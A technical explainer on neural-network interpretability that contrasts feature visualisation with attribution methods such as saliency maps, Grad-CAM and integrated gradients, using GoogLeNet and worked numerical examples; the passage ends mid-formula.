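# Feature visualisation and attribution: why finding the channels that matter and showing what they respond to are separate steps

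## What do feature visualisation and attribution each show?

Feature visualisation and attribution are two families of methods for studying the inside of a trained neural network. Feature visualisation produces a picture of what makes some part of the network respond strongly. Attribution takes one output, usually for one input, and divides responsibility for it among the input's pixels or the network's internal parts. Researchers developed both mainly on image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Both tend to produce an image, which is one reason people confuse them.

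### Inside an image classifier

Much of this work used GoogLeNet, a network that a largely Google-based team entered in an image-recognition contest in 2014. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) gives the network's dimensions layer by layer. The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network has 22 layers with learned weights. Its output is 1,000 numbers, one for each category in the contest, and the categories distinguish a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog.

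Most of those layers are convolutional, meaning that each has a set of small detectors and runs every detector at every position in the image. At each position, a detector takes a small window of the layer below, say 3 × 3 grid cells, multiplies the numbers there by its weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is called an activation, and one detector's activations across all positions form a channel.

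A layer turns its input into a block of activations with a height, a width and a depth. Height and width correspond to positions in the image, and depth is the number of channels. In GoogLeNet, the block measures 28 × 28 × 256 in a fairly early layer, 14 × 14 × 528 in a later one, and 7 × 7 × 1,024 at the end, so the grid gets coarser as the number of channels grows. The 14 × 14 × 528 block holds more than 100,000 activations for a single photograph.

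Such a block can be divided in several ways, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) emphasises the choice. Fixing a channel gives a 14 × 14 map of where that detector fired. Fixing a position gives 528 numbers describing everything the layer detected at that spot. Fixing both gives a single neuron's activation.

Each detector learns what to respond to during training, without anyone specifying it. Early layers mostly learn to detect edges and simple textures, and later layers learn to detect parts of objects and whole objects. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) built a tool that displays every channel live as a person moves things in front of a webcam. The fifth convolutional layer of their network has 256 channels on a 13 × 13 grid, and channel 151 responded to human, cat and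 lion faces. They trained the network on ImageNet, a photo collection with no "face" category, so presumably detecting faces helped it tell other things apart.

At the top, GoogLeNet averages each of its last 1,024 channels over the grid and forms 1,000 weighted sums of those averages. These sums, called logits, are the raw scores for the categories. A final step called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probability of each category also depends on the logits of all the others. If there were only two categories, cat and keyboard, each with a logit of 2, softmax would give each 50%. If the keyboard logit then dropped to −1 and the cat logit stayed at 2, the probability of cat would rise to 95%, although the evidence for a cat had not changed.

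People who want to explain the output "cat" therefore usually work with the logit. The quantity they pick is the target, which can also be the activation of a channel deep inside the network.

The other basic ingredient is the gradient, the rate at which the target changes when something else changes slightly. If the gradient of the cat logit with respect to one pixel value is 0.3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the target through the layers and computes the gradient for every pixel, and for every activation along the way, in a single pass. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but the methods here keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input or the activations.

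### Two questions

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, drew the distinction between the two methods that most later work has kept. They described feature visualisation as generating examples to show what a network, or part of one, is "looking for", meaning only which inputs raise its activation. Attribution starts with an existing example and aims to find which part of it was responsible for a given response. They also noted that the terminology was unsettled and that some papers had called attribution methods "feature visualization".

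Feature visualisation concerns a unit in general, over every input it might receive, while attribution concerns the network's response to a single input. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) make nearly the same distinction in *Explaining Explanations*. They compare explaining what information a network holds to explaining a program's data structures, and explaining why a particular input led to a particular output to explaining the program's execution trace.

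Feature visualisation and attribution are easy to confuse partly because they share their mathematics. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient of a class logit with respect to the image for both. For visualisation, they started from a blank image and followed the gradient upwards for many steps, producing an artificial picture of the class that was not tied to any photograph. For attribution, they computed the gradient once, at a real photograph, to map the pixels that mattered there.

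*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) uses the common slogan that attribution shows "where" and feature visualisation shows "what". The slogan is fair for heatmaps over pixels, but it fits less well when attribution scores channels, which have no single place in the image.

### Activation maximisation, step by step

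*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation, the standard way to synthesise a picture for a unit.

1. Choose the target. For a whole channel this is its activation summed, or averaged, over all positions in the grid.
2. Fill an image with random noise and run it through the network to get the channel's activation.
3. Backpropagate from the channel to the image, with the weights frozen. Every pixel value now has a gradient.
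4. Change each pixel value a little in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x, where x is the image, a the channel's activation and η a small step size.
5. Run the new image through and repeat until the activation stops rising much, or for a fixed number of steps.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps for their published images. Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), and applied the same loop to vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

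A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so among images of a given overall strength, the one that activates it most has the same pattern as its weights. In higher layers, finding the image requires a search, which could in principle stop at a different local maximum from each starting point. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit, on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. They were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

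The target can be a channel, a single neuron, a whole layer or a class logit. For classes, the softmax problem described above matters in practice, because an optimiser can raise the probability of "cat" by suppressing the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability and found the pictures weak. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from logits, but they were not sure this usual explanation was right, since optimising through softmax may simply be harder.

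### Why the procedure needs help

If the loop is run exactly as described on a modern image classifier, the activation climbs very high, but the picture is fine-grained noise. Olah and colleagues describe this as an optical illusion for neural networks and connect it with adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier gets them wrong. They say they do not fully understand the cause. Part of it seems to come from the layers that shrink the grid by skipping or pooling positions, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes back through them.

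The remedy is regularisation, which constrains the image to stay close to what real images look like. Yosinski and colleagues alternated between taking one step up the gradient and cleaning the image slightly, either by shrinking all pixel values a little so that a few extreme ones don't dominate, or by blurring. Blurring removes edges as well as noise, and a channel may depend on those edges.

Another tactic is to favour images that still activate the channel after small disturbances. Before each optimisation step, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. This rules out noise patterns that work only at one exact alignment. They also had the optimiser adjust the image's spatial frequencies, which range from broad areas of tone to fine grain, instead of its pixels. They first rescaled the frequencies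 so that fine detail had no initial advantage.

A learned prior is stronger still, where a second network that can generate realistic images supplies the candidates. The pictures look very good, but it is unclear which parts came from the classifier and which from the generator.

Fel and colleagues found that the 2017 method failed on newer and deeper networks, however many shifts and rotations they added. For a vision transformer, the synthesised images had far more energy in the high frequencies than natural photographs do. They fixed the strength of each frequency at its average over ImageNet and let the optimiser change only the phase, which is roughly where the light and dark bands of each frequency fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the optimiser can still change the part of the image that carries the content.

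### Real photographs in place of synthetic ones

We can also show what a channel responds to without synthesising an image, by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the channel most. These top-activating examples are, in a sense, the limit of regularisation, since every candidate is a real image.

Like other observational data, a channel's top photographs can leave it unclear which of several things that appear together caused the response. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* explains that if every top photograph shows a dog with a tennis ball, the channel may depend on the dog, the ball or both. Optimisation can separate these, since anything in the synthesised picture is there because it raised the activation. A handful of top photographs can also be too narrow. Yosinski and colleagues had a channel whose nine best photographs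 all showed dog faces, but it also fired on flowers printed on a blanket. The synthesised images contained a hint of flowers, which appeared in none of the nine photographs.

Synthesising an image tends to show only one version of what a channel responds to. Olah and colleagues show a GoogLeNet channel whose synthesised image looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When they optimised for several images that differed from each other, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Real photographs that activated the channel supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. It seems best to look at both synthesised images and real photographs.

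Both kinds of feature visualisation show a unit's extreme responses rather than its typical ones, and a synthesised image can be more extreme than anything in nature. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the method to a network that predicts activity in the human brain, targeting the region that responds to faces. The resulting images had recognisable eyes, noses and jaws. On the network's scale of predicted activity, the synthetic face scored about 0.34 and a portrait photograph 0.08.

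Maximisation also cannot show what switches a unit off. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, point out that a unit may have negative connections from, say, a snout detector, so that a snout lowers its activation. The maximising image will contain no snout, and a viewer cannot tell from the image that snouts matter. They therefore also optimise an image to minimise the unit's activation. In *Learned Features*, the maximising image for one GoogLeNet channel shows wheels, and the minimising image shows something with eyes.

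Attribution can also miss evidence that comes from the absence of features. If a network recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of spaniel features, an attribution map of a setter photograph can't highlight that evidence, because those features aren't in the image. Hesse and colleagues reveal it by computing the attribution for "Irish setter" on photographs of other things.

### Three pictures that are easy to confuse

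Yosinski and colleagues' face channel is a useful example. One of their test images contains a cat, and the network's top two predictions for it were "Egyptian cat" and "computer keyboard". Three different pictures could accompany that image.

The synthesised image for channel 151 shows face-like patterns. It stays the same whichever photograph is loaded, because no photograph was used to make it.

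Another is the channel's activation heatmap, its 13 × 13 grid of activations enlarged and laid over the photograph. It is bright on the cat's face, which shows where the channel fired but not what effect that had later in the network. The heatmap is computed by running the photograph forward through the network, with no gradient and no later target, so it would look the same whether the network went on to answer "cat" or "keyboard".

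In a saliency map for the "Egyptian cat" logit, the brightest pixels are those where a small change to the photograph would move the logit most. To make one, Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient of the logit with respect to the photograph's pixels, take absolute values, and keep the largest of the three colour values for each pixel. The map may well change if the target is "computer keyboard" instead. Such maps tend to highlight the object. The same team used theirs to draw bounding boxes for a 2013 localisation contest and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had been trained only on category labels.

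| Picture | Needs a photograph? | Needs an output to explain? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised image for a channel | No | No | What raises this channel's activation? |
| Activation heatmap of a channel | Yes | No | Where in this photograph did the channel fire? |
| Saliency map for a logit | Yes | Yes | Which pixels affected this score? |

The activation heatmap and the saliency map are easy to confuse because both are coloured blurs over the same photograph. The synthesised image and the saliency map are hard to relate to each other for a different reason. *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin et al., 2024) shows an iguana photograph that raises several class logits in GoogLeNet at once. The saliency maps mark a region for each class but don't show what in that region counted as evidence. The synthesised images show an idealised example of each class, and it is hard to find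 any of these in the iguana.

Attribution can start from a hidden channel instead of a logit, and it can stop at a hidden layer instead of the pixels. With channel 151, the face channel, as the target, the same backward pass gives a map of the pixels that affected it. With a logit as the target and a hidden layer as the stopping point, attribution gives one score per channel. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) defines attribution to include both scores for input features and scores for intermediate components. For one photograph and one logit, stopping at GoogLeNet's 14 × 14 × 528 block gives 528 scores. The highest-scoring channel is then known only by its index, and someone still has to find out what it detects.

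## Why can a channel's importance not be read from its picture?

The picture of what a channel responds to depends only on the layers up to and including its own, while the layers above determine how much the channel counts towards a given label. Suppose GoogLeNet labels a photograph "sports car" and a researcher wants to know which of the 528 channels in its 14 × 14 block were responsible. The researcher could synthesise an image for each channel and pick the ones that show wheels and windscreens. Some of those channels may well matter, but picking them by eye means guessing how the upper layers work.

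### Cutting the network in two

A network f can be split in two at the layer of interest. The lower part, h, takes an image x and computes the layer's activations, z = h(x). The upper part, g, takes those activations and computes the target, such as a logit, so f(x) = g(h(x)). *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls this split a slice and allows it at any layer.

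Activation maximisation for channel j follows the gradient of that channel's activation with respect to the image. It never runs g, so deleting the upper layers beforehand would not change the result. The same is true of top-activating examples, which come from ranking photographs by the channel's activation. If two networks share h and differ in g, every channel in that layer has the same picture in both.

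Attribution requires g. Leino and colleagues define the influence of channel j as ∂g/∂z_j at z = h(x), the rate at which the target changes with that channel's activation at this input. They also average this influence over many inputs, such as all photographs of cats, to find what matters for a whole class. For a single photograph, h affects the score only through the activations z, so the score doesn't depend on how the channel would respond to other images. The channel's picture summarises those responses.

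The pictures and the scores can therefore change independently. Replacing g changes the scores but not the pictures. If h is replaced by a function that gives the same activations on this photograph, the scores stay the same, even if the new channels respond to quite different things on all other images.

An ordinary classifier already has many versions of g on top of the same h. GoogLeNet has 1,000 logits, and each is a possible target with its own g, so for one photograph a channel has one picture and 1,000 scores. Researchers also replace part of g when they adapt a network to a new task. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network on ImageNet, then kept its layers and retrained only the final classifier for other photo collections, such as Caltech-101. Every channel kept its picture, but its effect on the output now depended on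 new weights.

### Three channels and one logit

Take a layer with only three channels and a photograph of a delivery van parked on a lawn. The channels' pictures show lettering, wheels and grass, and their activations on this photograph are 8, 2 and 3. The target is the "van" logit, and the upper part of the network computes it as

y = 0·z₁ + 1.5·z₂ − 0.5·z₃ + 1

which comes to 0 + 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Because g is a plain weighted sum, the logit splits exactly into parts. Each channel contributes its activation times its weight, which here equals gradient × activation, and the constant 1 belongs to no channel.

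A different g, perhaps one for the "bookshop" logit, could have weights 0.5, 0 and 0 on the same channels for the same photograph.

| Channel | Picture shows | Activation | Contribution, weights (0, 1.5, −0.5) | Contribution, weights (0.5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lettering | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Wheels | 2 | +3 | 0 |
| 3 | Grass | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |

Ranking the channels by activation would put lettering first by a wide margin and grass second, but with the original weights lettering contributes nothing to the "van" score and grass lowers it. With the new weights, all the support for "van" comes from lettering and the wheels no longer contribute, although the pictures and activations are unchanged.

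Channels with quite different pictures can also have the same score. If the lettering weight were 0.375 and the others kept their original values, lettering and wheels would contribute 3 each. Channels with similar pictures can have different scores, because each has its own connections to the layers above. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes several floppy-ear channels in GoogLeNet that seem to differ slightly in how droopy or long an ear they prefer and in what surrounds it. Nobody could tell from their pictures alone which of them mattered for a given photo of a Labrador.

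The channel's contribution also depends on the photograph. If a hedge hides the wheels, z₂ falls to 0 and so does the contribution, although the channel's picture and weight are unchanged.

In real networks, however, g is usually not a weighted sum. Suppose y = max(0, 1.5·z₂ − z₁), so that lettering suppresses the evidence from wheels. On the van, 1.5·2 − 8 is negative, so the output is 0. A small change in the wheel channel makes no difference, so its gradient × activation is 0. On a van with fainter lettering, where z₁ = 1, the wheel channel's activation is still 2, but the output is 2 and the channel scores 1.5 × 2 = 3. A channel's importance can thus depend on the activations of other channels, which a picture made for that channel alone does not show.

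GoogLeNet's last step has the simple form, with 1,024 channels instead of three. Each logit is a weighted sum of the channels' average activations, so multiplying a channel's average activation by its weight gives its exact contribution to the logit. Many layers lie between a lower layer and the logits, so there the same product only estimates a channel's effect.

### Activation and influence in trained networks

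Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they recorded the activation of the strongest channel in their network's fifth layer and the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph with several people and a dog, the strongest channel responded to the faces, but the classifier was sensitive to the dog.

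In their remaining example, a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest channel and the prediction both depended on the dog's face. Covering the face lowered both the channel's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian". With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". Three hand-picked photographs can't show how often the strongest channel and the prediction depend on different parts of an image. Covering a wheel also changes many channels at once, so the experiment doesn't identify which channel the prediction depended on. It does show that the most active channel can be a poor guide to what the prediction depends on.

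Leino and colleagues compared the two guides more directly, using the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. This layer has 4,096 units and no spatial grid. For a given class, they kept some units, set the rest to zero, and checked how many images of that class the network still recognised. They chose which units to keep either by influence on the class, taking the strongest positive and strongest negative units, or by average activation on images of the class.

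Choosing units by influence worked better than choosing them by activation for all five randomly chosen classes. For chainsaws, the reduced network recognised 71% of the images with units chosen by influence and 21% with units chosen by activation, while the full network recognised 14%. The gap between the two methods was smallest for park benches, at 71% against 63%. The reduced network matched the full network with as few as 1% of the units when they were chosen by influence, but needed at least half when they were chosen by activation. With only about 1% chosen by activation, it recognised none of the images.

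The size of each subset was tuned for the best result, and five classes in one network are a small sample. Still, a channel's activation on a photograph gives information that its picture can't, because the picture is the same for every photograph. If choosing channels by activation falls this far short, choosing them by picture alone is unlikely to do better.

They also changed the target while keeping the photograph and the network fixed. For a photograph of a sports car, the two most influential units in a convolutional layer responded to the wheel and the side of the car. To find what separated "sports car" from "convertible", they then used the difference between the two outputs as the target. The most influential unit for this target responded to the region of the hard top. That result is sensible, but nobody could have predicted it from the channels' pictures without knowing the target.

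### Receptive and projective fields

Neuroscience distinguishes a neuron's receptive field, which is what it responds to in the input, from its projective field, which is its effect on later stages. The subtitle of *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) is "neural function arises from both receptive and projective fields".

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) apply the terms receptive field and projective field to units in image classifiers, and treat a unit's contribution as a combination of the two. They argue that most interpretability methods study activations, which reflect only the receptive field, so researchers have to test a unit's effect separately by removing or perturbing it.

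Measurements on 50,000 ImageNet photographs showed that, at every layer examined in ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Many channels fire on a typical photograph, but only a few contribute much to the predicted class, and some active channels lower its score. Since activations in this network are never negative, an activation heatmap doesn't show whether a channel supports or opposes the prediction.

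Neuroscientists use "receptive field" to cover both the patch of the image that can affect a unit and the pattern in that patch that makes the unit respond. People who work on convolutional networks often use the term for the patch alone. Feature visualisation is a way of studying the receptive field in the neuroscientists' sense. Channel attribution, with a logit as the target, combines the projective field with the activation on one photograph.

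### Limits of the argument

The argument applies only when there are layers between the channel and the output. A logit has no later layers that could cancel its response, so an image that maximises the "Egyptian cat" logit shows what the whole network responds to for that class.

Even a picture of the "Egyptian cat" logit does not show which parts of a photograph raised that logit. If the target is the probability of "Egyptian cat", softmax makes it depend on the logits of the other classes too, and the picture does not show those.

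Another objection is that g and h are not really independent, because training adjusts both at once and the gradient reaches h through g. If the upper layers made no use of a channel throughout training, the channel would receive no gradient from the task and would be unlikely to become a clear wheel detector. So in a trained network, a clear picture of a wheel is some evidence that the network uses wheels for something. The f = g∘h argument shows that importance doesn't follow from the picture, but experiments are needed to find out whether the two tend to go together. Some experiments test this by comparing how selective a unit is with how much the network's performance drops when the unit is removed.

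Even if such experiments found a strong tendency across channels, it would not settle the usual question, which is about one channel, one photograph and one target. The wheel detector may count towards "bus", "tractor" and "sports car" and against "sleigh", but its picture would be the same in all four cases.

The claim that, for one photograph, h matters only through the activations holds for scores that use the gradient at the photograph itself. Other scores average over a path of inputs from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photograph. *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation for the attribution library Captum, covers several of these, including internal influence, which averages ∂g/∂z over the activations that h produces along the path.

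A small example shows why h then matters more. Let g(z) = 3·min(z, 1), so the target rises with the channel's activation up to 1 and stays flat after that. In two networks, the channel's activation is 0 for the black image and 2 for the photograph. Along the path between them, it grows steadily in network A, as 2α, and slowly at first in network B, as 2α², where α is the fraction of the path covered. The gradient is 3 until the activation reaches 1, about 50% of the way along the path in A and 71% in B, and 0 after that. The average gradient along the path is therefore 1.5 for A and about 2.1 for B, although g and the final activation are the same.

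Layer integrated gradients, another method in the library, instead follows a straight path between the two sets of activations, so it depends on h only at the path's ends. On this example it gives 3 for both networks. All of these scores still depend on g, so a channel's picture isn't enough to calculate any of them.

### One name for two methods

The confusion comes partly from the loose vocabulary of the early papers. Zeiler and Fergus used the heading "Feature Visualization" for pictures computed from particular photographs. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) covers methods, now called attribution, that trace an output back to the pixels of an input image.

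Simonyan and colleagues called both their class images and their saliency maps "visualisation techniques". If the logit is just a weighted sum of pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, both show the classifier's weights. The gradient with respect to the image is w for every photograph, so the saliency map shows the sizes of the weights. The class image maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where the second term penalises large pixel values. At the maximum, the gradient w − 2λI is zero, so I = w/(2λ), which is the weights rescaled.

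In a deep network, a picture of what a channel responds to does not show how much the channel affects the output. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the logit near a given photograph I₀ by a weighted sum whose weights are the gradient at I₀. These weights change from one photograph to the next, so the saliency map changes too. The paper applies both feature visualisation and saliency maps to logits, which are themselves outputs. The question of whether a visualised unit matters to the output therefore arises only when the unit is a hidden channel.

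### Sharp pictures that hardly depend on the class

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation further blur the distinction between feature visualisation and attribution. They produce crisp, attractive pictures from a photograph, and people have used them for both purposes.

Zeiler and Fergus developed the deconvolution method to see what excites channels in the higher layers. The method runs a photograph through the network, keeps one activation in the chosen layer, and sets all the others in that layer to zero. It then sends the signal back down to the pixels through a reversed copy of the network. The network's pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small window, so they have no exact inverse. To approximate one, the method records the position of each largest value on the way up, in what Zeiler and Fergus called switches. At each layer on the way down, it puts values back where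 the switches point, sets negative ones to zero, and applies the layer's filters in flipped form.

Each picture resembles a small piece of the photograph with some structures emphasised. Each channel has nine, made from its nine highest activations and shown beside the original patches. For one fifth-layer channel, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

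Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure is almost the same as computing a gradient. The two differ in how the signal passes back through a ReLU, a unit that replaces negative values with zero. The gradient lets the signal through wherever the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, while deconvolution lets it through wherever the returning signal is itself positive.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both conditions and called the result guided backpropagation. They had built a network without pooling layers, so it had no switches, and deconvolution failed to give recognisable pictures of its higher layers. The combined rule gave sharper pictures than either of the others. For three units, the rules work like this:

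| Unit's input on the way up | Signal coming back down | True gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation discards every unit that would lower the target. For the van, it would drop the grass channel, whose returning signal is −0.5. Springenberg and colleagues call the output of both modified rules an "imputed" version of the gradient. They also note that deconvolution with switches depends on the photograph and so does not directly visualise learned features. They still presented guided backpropagation as a way of visualising the concepts that higher layers learn.

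In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether such pictures characterise the chosen unit. They kept everything recorded in the forward pass fixed and started the backward pass from the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, or a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially for deep layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the pooling switches and the record of which ReLUs were active determine most of the picture.

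One explanation for why the pictures seemed so informative about channels is that Zeiler and Fergus first searched for photographs that strongly excite the channel, so the photographs already represented it before deconvolution. Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it starts from noise and updates the switches and ReLU records as the image changes.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why the pictures look so good by analysing a small convolutional network with random weights. The filters that fire on a patch of the photograph are those whose weights point roughly the same way as the patch. Adding up many such filters cancels their random differences and leaves a copy of the patch. The true gradient adds them with about as many negative signs as positive ones, so the copies also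 cancel, leaving noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative terms, so the copies reinforce each other and the photograph reappears, whichever logit the backward pass starts from.

They confirmed this with a photograph of a tabby cat and 256 random filters. In the untrained network, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of the cat, while the true gradient produced noise. In a trained network, the convolutional filters keep some image patches, such as those without edges, from reaching the higher layers, so the background fades and the network looks as though it had concentrated on the object.

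They also tested whether the pictures from a trained VGG-16 depend on the class. For each of 10,000 photographs, they picked two logits at random and measured the distance between the resulting pictures. This distance was much larger for saliency maps than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation. Then they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed a great deal, but the deconvolution and guided backpropagation pictures hardly changed.

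The test closest to the f = g∘h argument kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and gave the fully connected layers above them random weights. The guided backpropagation picture stayed almost the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a fuller version of this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They used Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, and replaced its trained weights with random ones block by block from the top down. Plain gradients changed, as an attribution should when the upper part of the network changes, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's channel heatmaps using gradients. Guided backpropagation's pictures did not change, even when the whole network was randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

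Researchers disagree about how much guided backpropagation depends on the network's weights. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports a repeat of the randomisation test in which it did depend on them. Nie and colleagues also saw a difference between random and trained networks, because trained filters remove the background, and randomising only the first convolutional layer made their picture blurry. The pictures probably depend somewhat on the convolutional layers and very little on the layers above, which would explain the conflicting results. The 2019 paper agrees that guided backpropagation does not discriminate between classes, and a recent survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), says the same of both guided backpropagation and deconvolution.

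Plain saliency maps are more contested. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that these, too, changed little with the chosen unit in deep layers, and that they highlighted whatever foreground object the photograph contained. Nie and colleagues found them very sensitive to the class. Mahendran and Vedaldi mostly judged by eye, while Nie and colleagues computed distances between pictures. Both results may be right, because two noisy maps can differ at nearly every pixel and still cover the same object.

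### Neuron attribution and layer attribution

The names are still confusing in current software. Captum sorts its methods into three groups. Primary attribution scores the input features by their effect on the output, layer attribution scores the neurons of a hidden layer by their effect on the output, and neuron attribution scores the input features by their effect on one hidden neuron. If the network is cut at that hidden layer, layer attribution concerns the part after the cut (g) and neuron attribution concerns the part before it (h). Someone who wants to know how important a neuron is might reasonably choose "neuron attribution", but the result shows which pixels drove the neuron, not how the neuron affected the output.

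The official PyTorch tutorial for the library adds to the confusion by describing layer attribution as a method that "examines the activity of a model's hidden layer" after a particular input, and neuron attribution as the same for a single neuron. This describes the activations, and it fits Layer Activation, one of the library's layer methods, which returns them. On the photograph of the van, Layer Activation would return 8, 2 and 3, while Layer Gradient X Activation, another layer method, would return 0, 3 and −1.5.

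## How do gradient-based methods score a channel's importance?

After one backward pass from a logit, each of the 528 channels in GoogLeNet's 14 × 14 block has 196 activations and 196 gradients, one of each per position. An importance score reduces these to a single number per channel. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which can give different answers about which channel mattered most and even about whether a channel raised or lowered the logit.

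In the formulas below, a is a channel's activation at one position, g is the gradient of the target with respect to that activation, and Σ is the sum over all the channel's positions.

### Scores from one backward pass

The simplest score is the plain gradient, Σ g. It measures how fast the target would rise if the channel's activation increased by the same small amount at every position. For a single photograph, it is the influence measure of Leino and colleagues summed over positions.

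The plain gradient doesn't account for how strongly the channel fired, so a channel that was inactive everywhere in the photograph can still score highly. It also depends on the scale of the channel's activations, which is arbitrary. If we multiply all of a channel's activations by 10 and divide the weights that act on them by 10, the network's outputs stay the same, but the channel's gradient falls to a tenth of its old value.

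Gradient × activation avoids both problems. For a channel it is

Σ g·a

which estimates how far the target would fall if the channel's activations all dropped to zero. A silent channel scores zero, and in the rescaling example the tenfold rise in activation cancels the fall in the gradient. The score also has a sign, so it separates channels that support the target from channels that oppose it. Its weakness is the assumption that the gradient stays the same all the way down to zero. That held for the delivery van's weighted sum, but elsewhere it may be far from true.

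### Why the order of multiplying and averaging matters

Grad-CAM is probably the best-known method for weighting channels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define a channel's weight for a class as its average gradient,

α = (1/N) Σ g

where N is the number of positions. They multiply each channel's activation map by its weight, add the maps together, and set negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap of the regions that support the class. They drop negative values because those probably belong to other categories, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

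The weight α is the plain gradient divided by N, so on its own it has the same faults as a channel score. Before negative values are removed, a channel adds α·Σa to the heatmap in total. This resembles gradient × activation, but it averages the gradient before multiplying by the activations, which can give a different score.

Suppose a layer has two positions, where a channel has activations 4 and 0 and gradients 0 and 1. Multiplying each activation by its gradient and then summing gives 4·0 + 0·1 = 0. Averaging the gradients first, as Grad-CAM does, gives a weight of 0.5 and a total of 0.5·(4 + 0) = 2. The channel fires only where small changes to it don't affect the target, but Grad-CAM still adds 2 to the heatmap there. If the gradients are 1 and 0 instead, the products sum to 4, but Grad-CAM still gives 2. In general, averaging first overstates the importance of a channel that fires where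 its gradient is below average and understates it for one that fires where its gradient is above average.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem for heatmaps. A single weight per channel can scale the channel's map or flip its sign, but it can't change the relative sizes of the values within it. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then sums over channels. Summing the same products over positions instead gives gradient × activation for each channel. They prove that HiResCAM highlights only locations that raised the class score if it uses the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows.

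The two orders agree when the gradient is the same at every position, as in GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer. The network averages each channel in that layer over a 7 × 7 grid, so the gradient at every position is the channel's weight divided by 49. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer feeds fully connected layers that have separate weights for each position, so the two orders can disagree.

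Selvaraju and colleagues drew bounding boxes from heatmaps of VGG-16 and reported a localisation error of 56.5% for Grad-CAM, against 61.1% for saliency maps. But a map can score well on this test by covering the object, whether or not the network used all of it. Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM's maps are often bigger and smoother than HiResCAM's, which could improve the bounding boxes while misrepresenting what the network relied on. Neither result is strong evidence of how well α ranks channels.

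### Scores that follow a path from a baseline

A gradient at the photograph describes only small changes around it. To account for the whole logit, we need to know how the target built up from some starting point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients for this purpose. The method takes a baseline for which the network's prediction is close to zero and blends it gradually into the photograph. If xᵢ is a pixel's value in the photograph and x′ᵢ its value in the baseline, the pixel's score is

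(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂y/∂xᵢ along the path

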